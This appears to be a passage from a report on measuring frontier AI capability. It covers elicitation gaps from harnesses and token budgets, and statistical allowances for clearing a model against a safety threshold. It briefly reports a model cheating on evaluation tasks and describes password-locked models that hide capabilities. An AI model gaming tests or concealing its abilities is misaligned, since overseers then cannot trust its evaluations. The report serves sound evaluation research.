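OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3 % on the public games with that harness. When it kept its reasoning and summarised old material, it scored 38.3 % and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the later results for Astra, from the benchmark's organisers, are consistent with its findings.

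Mixing the two measurands produces misleading comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 % with Sol's 7.8 %, which had also appeared in the outlet's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 %, so the like-for-like difference is 55 points instead of 92.

### Gaps from limited budgets

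Testers also limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may process in each attempt. The AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular ran recent models on computer-security tasks with unusually large limits. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 % of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

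A later article, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explains why a fixed token budget biases scores downward. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer also require more tokens, so the budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The effect is large when testers express capability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes with a given probability. For the newest models and an 80 % success rate, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon on security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so comparing them does not cancel the bias. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60 % steeper with the larger budget.

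*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics and medicine, and likewise concludes that tests run with little compute may miss capabilities that appear only with more. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving on all four benchmarks as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gains became smaller. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice the way it can check a program by running it.

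### Cases with little or no gap

METR (2026) found that using a developer's own harness gave no advantage on its software tasks. It compared its general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, and resampled the results many times to see which harness did better. Claude Code beat METR's simplest harness in 50.7 % of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat a more elaborate METR harness in 14.5 % for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. GPT-5 often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist, so some of Codex's failures may have come from a mismatch with the test.

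Older experiments separate the effect of training from that of the harness. On 195 fairly easy tasks, METR (2024) measured a success rate of 5 % for the original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and 30 % for the June 2023 version. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, but the rate rose only to 38 %, an increase that was not statistically significant. METR had chosen tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents, which may have exaggerated the gap. However, it could not retrain the model freely and left many known techniques untried.

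Gaps range from nothing measurable to more than 80 points, and a tester needs a good reason to use a gap measured on a different model or benchmark.

### Clearing a system against a threshold

Suppose a developer will apply stricter safeguards to any system that could solve more than 53 % of a certain kind of task. The system solves 80 of 200 tasks, so its score is 0.40. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the standard uncertainty is

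u = √(0.40 × 0.60/200) = 0.035.

This figure describes how well the score represents similar tasks. Someone interested only in these 200 tasks could leave out the uncertainty from sampling them. NIST's *New Report*, which in February 2026 announced guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, concerns the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and generalised accuracy.

Earlier experiments suggest that better elicitation would add 0.07, which the developer at first treats as exactly known. The best estimate is therefore 0.47 and the bias ratio is 2. The developer clears the system only if the upper limit of the interval is below 0.53. For k = 2, and for Ue at 95 %, the upper limits are:

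| Scheme | Gap exactly known | Gap with a standard uncertainty of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| RSSU | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ue | 0.528 | 0.55 |
| SUMU and SUMUMax | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| RSSuc | 0.56 | 0.57 |

If the gap is known exactly, the system is cleared under RSSU, under Ue and when the gap is ignored, but not under SUMU, SUMUMax or RSSuc. The probability that the system is above the threshold is 4.3 %, which is within the 5 % risk that Ue allows at the upper limit but above the 2.3 % that SUMU allows. A developer can reasonably choose either level. At this bias ratio, RSSU allows a 20 % risk.

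The gap is unlikely to be exactly known. Suppose the developer measured it on 200 other tasks, of which the system solved 26 only with the better set-up and 12 only with the ordinary one. The difference is 14 tasks, or 0.07, and its standard uncertainty is

√[(0.13 + 0.06 − 0.07²)/200] = 0.03.

Including this raises u_c to 0.046 and the SUMU limit to 0.56. The probability that the system is above the threshold is now 9.7 %, and the system no longer counts as below the threshold even when Ue is used.

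If the developer had run the better set-up on the original 200 tasks, it could report the higher score and would not need any of these schemes. A separate estimate of the gap is useful only when the better set-up is too expensive or slow to use every time, or became available after the test.

More tasks help only if the interval allows for the gap. With 800 tasks and a known gap of 0.07, u falls to 0.017 and the SUMU limit to 0.505, so the developer could clear the system. Without an allowance, the limit would fall to 0.435, below the best estimate of 0.47, and coverage would drop from 50 % to about 2 %.

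The gap matters much less for a claim that a system *exceeds* a threshold. Whatever the size of the gap, the score of 0.40 supports the claim, with 95 % confidence, that the system can solve at least 34 % of such tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their evaluations as such lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions. This is sound advice for reporting, but a lower bound cannot show that a system is safe to release.

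### How evaluators allow for the gap

METR's 2024 protocol comes closest to the GUM's treatment of a known bias. The developer runs the tasks, combines the results into a score, adjusts the score for further elicitation or training, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. If the safety argument requires 95 % confidence and the interval includes the threshold, METR tells the developer to collect more runs or treat the model as above the threshold. In the example, adding 0.07 to the score gives 0.47 ± 0.07, the same interval that SUMU gives, so the developer could not clear the system. METR gives only rough estimates of the adjustment and doesn't specify how to include its uncertainty.

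In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked possible causes of underestimation one at a time. It estimated the model's time horizon at a 50 % success rate as 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 % interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that none of these changes would affect its risk assessment.

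However, errors in the same direction accumulate. If the two effects multiplied, the horizon would be about 4 hours 55 minutes, still inside the interval but much nearer its upper end. METR had good reasons not to adopt that figure, because cheating is not the ability it wanted to measure and it had looked for faulty tasks only among the failures. There was no sign of a gap with other harnesses, and the estimated horizon with Codex was less than an hour.

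METR could not test for everything itself, so it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR did not verify this independently. For models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, METR extrapolated past progress and took the 97.5th percentile of its simulated results, 13 hours 25 minutes. This cautious upper limit allows for future improvement, but not for an elicitation gap in the model METR had tested.

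The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to reduce the gap between measured and actual capability instead of adding an allowance for it. Its 2025 checklist covers experimental design, prompts, tools and harnesses. AISI now also tests models with several budgets and checks whether scores are still rising at the largest. It wants to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, which would require estimating the gap and its uncertainty.

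General guidance does not cover how to get from a measured gap to a decision. A best practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, lists analysis and reporting among the draft's subjects but doesn't mention a formula for under-elicitation.

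None of these evaluators was found to use SUMU, SUMUMax, Ue, RSSuc or RSSU to account for an elicitation gap. The published practice of METR and the AI Security Institute described here does not include these schemes, though a developer may have used one in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

### No reference material for capability

AI testers have no equivalent of a chemist's certified reference material, because nobody has certified any model's true capability. The nearest substitute is a password-locked model, which researchers train to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Its score with the password shows the hidden capability, which testers without the password can then try to recover.

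*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews experiments in which training a password-locked model on a few good examples often recovered the capabilities the lock had hidden. If a model solves 60% of tasks with the password and 54% after elicitation without it, the recovery ratio is 54/60, or 0.9. Dividing another system's score of 0.40 by this ratio would give about 0.44.

Testing elicitation on a password-locked capability has the same weakness as measuring recovery by spiking. A deliberately locked capability may be easier to recover than one that is hard to reach for another reason. Some locks may also resist further elicitation. The test covers only one cause of a low score, so it provides no information about others, such as a harness that discards the model's reasoning or a budget that runs out.

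Without a certified value, a tester can observe only the difference between the original set-up and the best one tried. Apart from random error, this is a lower bound on the full gap, which can be much larger. On ARC-AGI-3, someone who tested Astra on the Standard harness at high effort and then at max would have observed a gap of 7.9 points and estimated its capability at 62.7 %. Changing the harness while keeping effort at high added 45.1 points.

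Linear addition of the known bias does not protect against undiscovered bias. In the threshold example, suppose the observed gap of 0.07 is exact but better elicitation would add another 0.05. The true value then lies above the SUMU limit 28 % of the time instead of 2.3 %. It lies above the RSSuc limit 15 % of the time, even though RSSuc is usually the more cautious scheme at this bias ratio.

Random error can also make the observed gap too large. If a tester tries five equally good set-ups on separate sets of 200 tasks, the best of the five scores will on average be 0.04 above the true score they share. Subtracting the original score from this best score would create a gap where none exists. METR's protocol reduces this problem by having testers improve the set-up on one group of tasks and measure performance on another.

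Gap estimates can also become outdated. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before 500,000 tokens, so a tester in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that a larger budget would add nothing. By 2026, some models were solving new tasks with a hundred times as many tokens.

For scores near 100 %, adding a constant gap can push the upper limit above 1. A score of 0.90 on 200 tasks has a standard uncertainty of 0.021, and adding a gap of 0.07 and twice that uncertainty gives an upper limit of 1.01. The tester can cut the interval off at 1, but the gap probably also varies with the score. The tester could instead assume that better elicitation multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. An increase from 0.40 to 0.47 multiplies the odds by 1.33, which would raise a score of 0.90 to only 0.92 and one of 0.05 to 0.07. This keeps the result below 100 %, but the factor need not be the same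 for every task and could be much larger for a difficult benchmark, as in a hypothetical example from AISI where a larger budget raises the score from 5 % to 30 %.

### Correction, bound or distribution

It is best to correct for the part of the gap that testers can observe, preferably by running the better set-up on the tasks in question. This may cost less than people expect. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost about $10,000. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the tester can afford, the tester has to allow for the rest of the gap in some other way.

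A bound on the full gap would guarantee coverage for every gap up to that size. With a bound of 0.15, the upper limit in the example is 0.40 + 0.15 + 1.645 × 0.035, or 0.61. But few testers could defend such a bound, because a change of harness changed the score by 36 points even at Astra's highest effort setting. The only bound that needs no evidence is the distance to a perfect score, here 0.60, and with that bound a developer could never clear a system.

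The calculation is more useful in reverse. The largest gap for which the developer could still clear the system with 95 % confidence is

0.53 − 0.40 − 1.645 × 0.035 = 0.072.

Experiments have already found a gap of 0.07, so the decision depends on the full gap being barely larger than that. People who disagree about the likely gap can still use the 0.072 figure without claiming that it is a real limit.

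A one-sided distribution for the undiscovered remainder gives a probability instead. Suppose the observed gap is exactly 0.07 and the remainder is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.03. The probability that the system is above the threshold rises from 4.3 % to 23 %, and the upper limit of an equal-tailed 95 % interval is 0.60. If the remainder is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.06, the probability is 22 % and the limit is 0.58.

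The shape of the distribution matters little here, but its mean was a guess. Testers could replace the guess with data by retesting older models with newer methods and recording how much the scores rise. METR's work on GPT-4, which compared harnesses from about a year of development, is a small example. Such data would still not include any capability that the newer methods fail to elicit, and they would apply to a new model only if its scores were too low by a similar amount.
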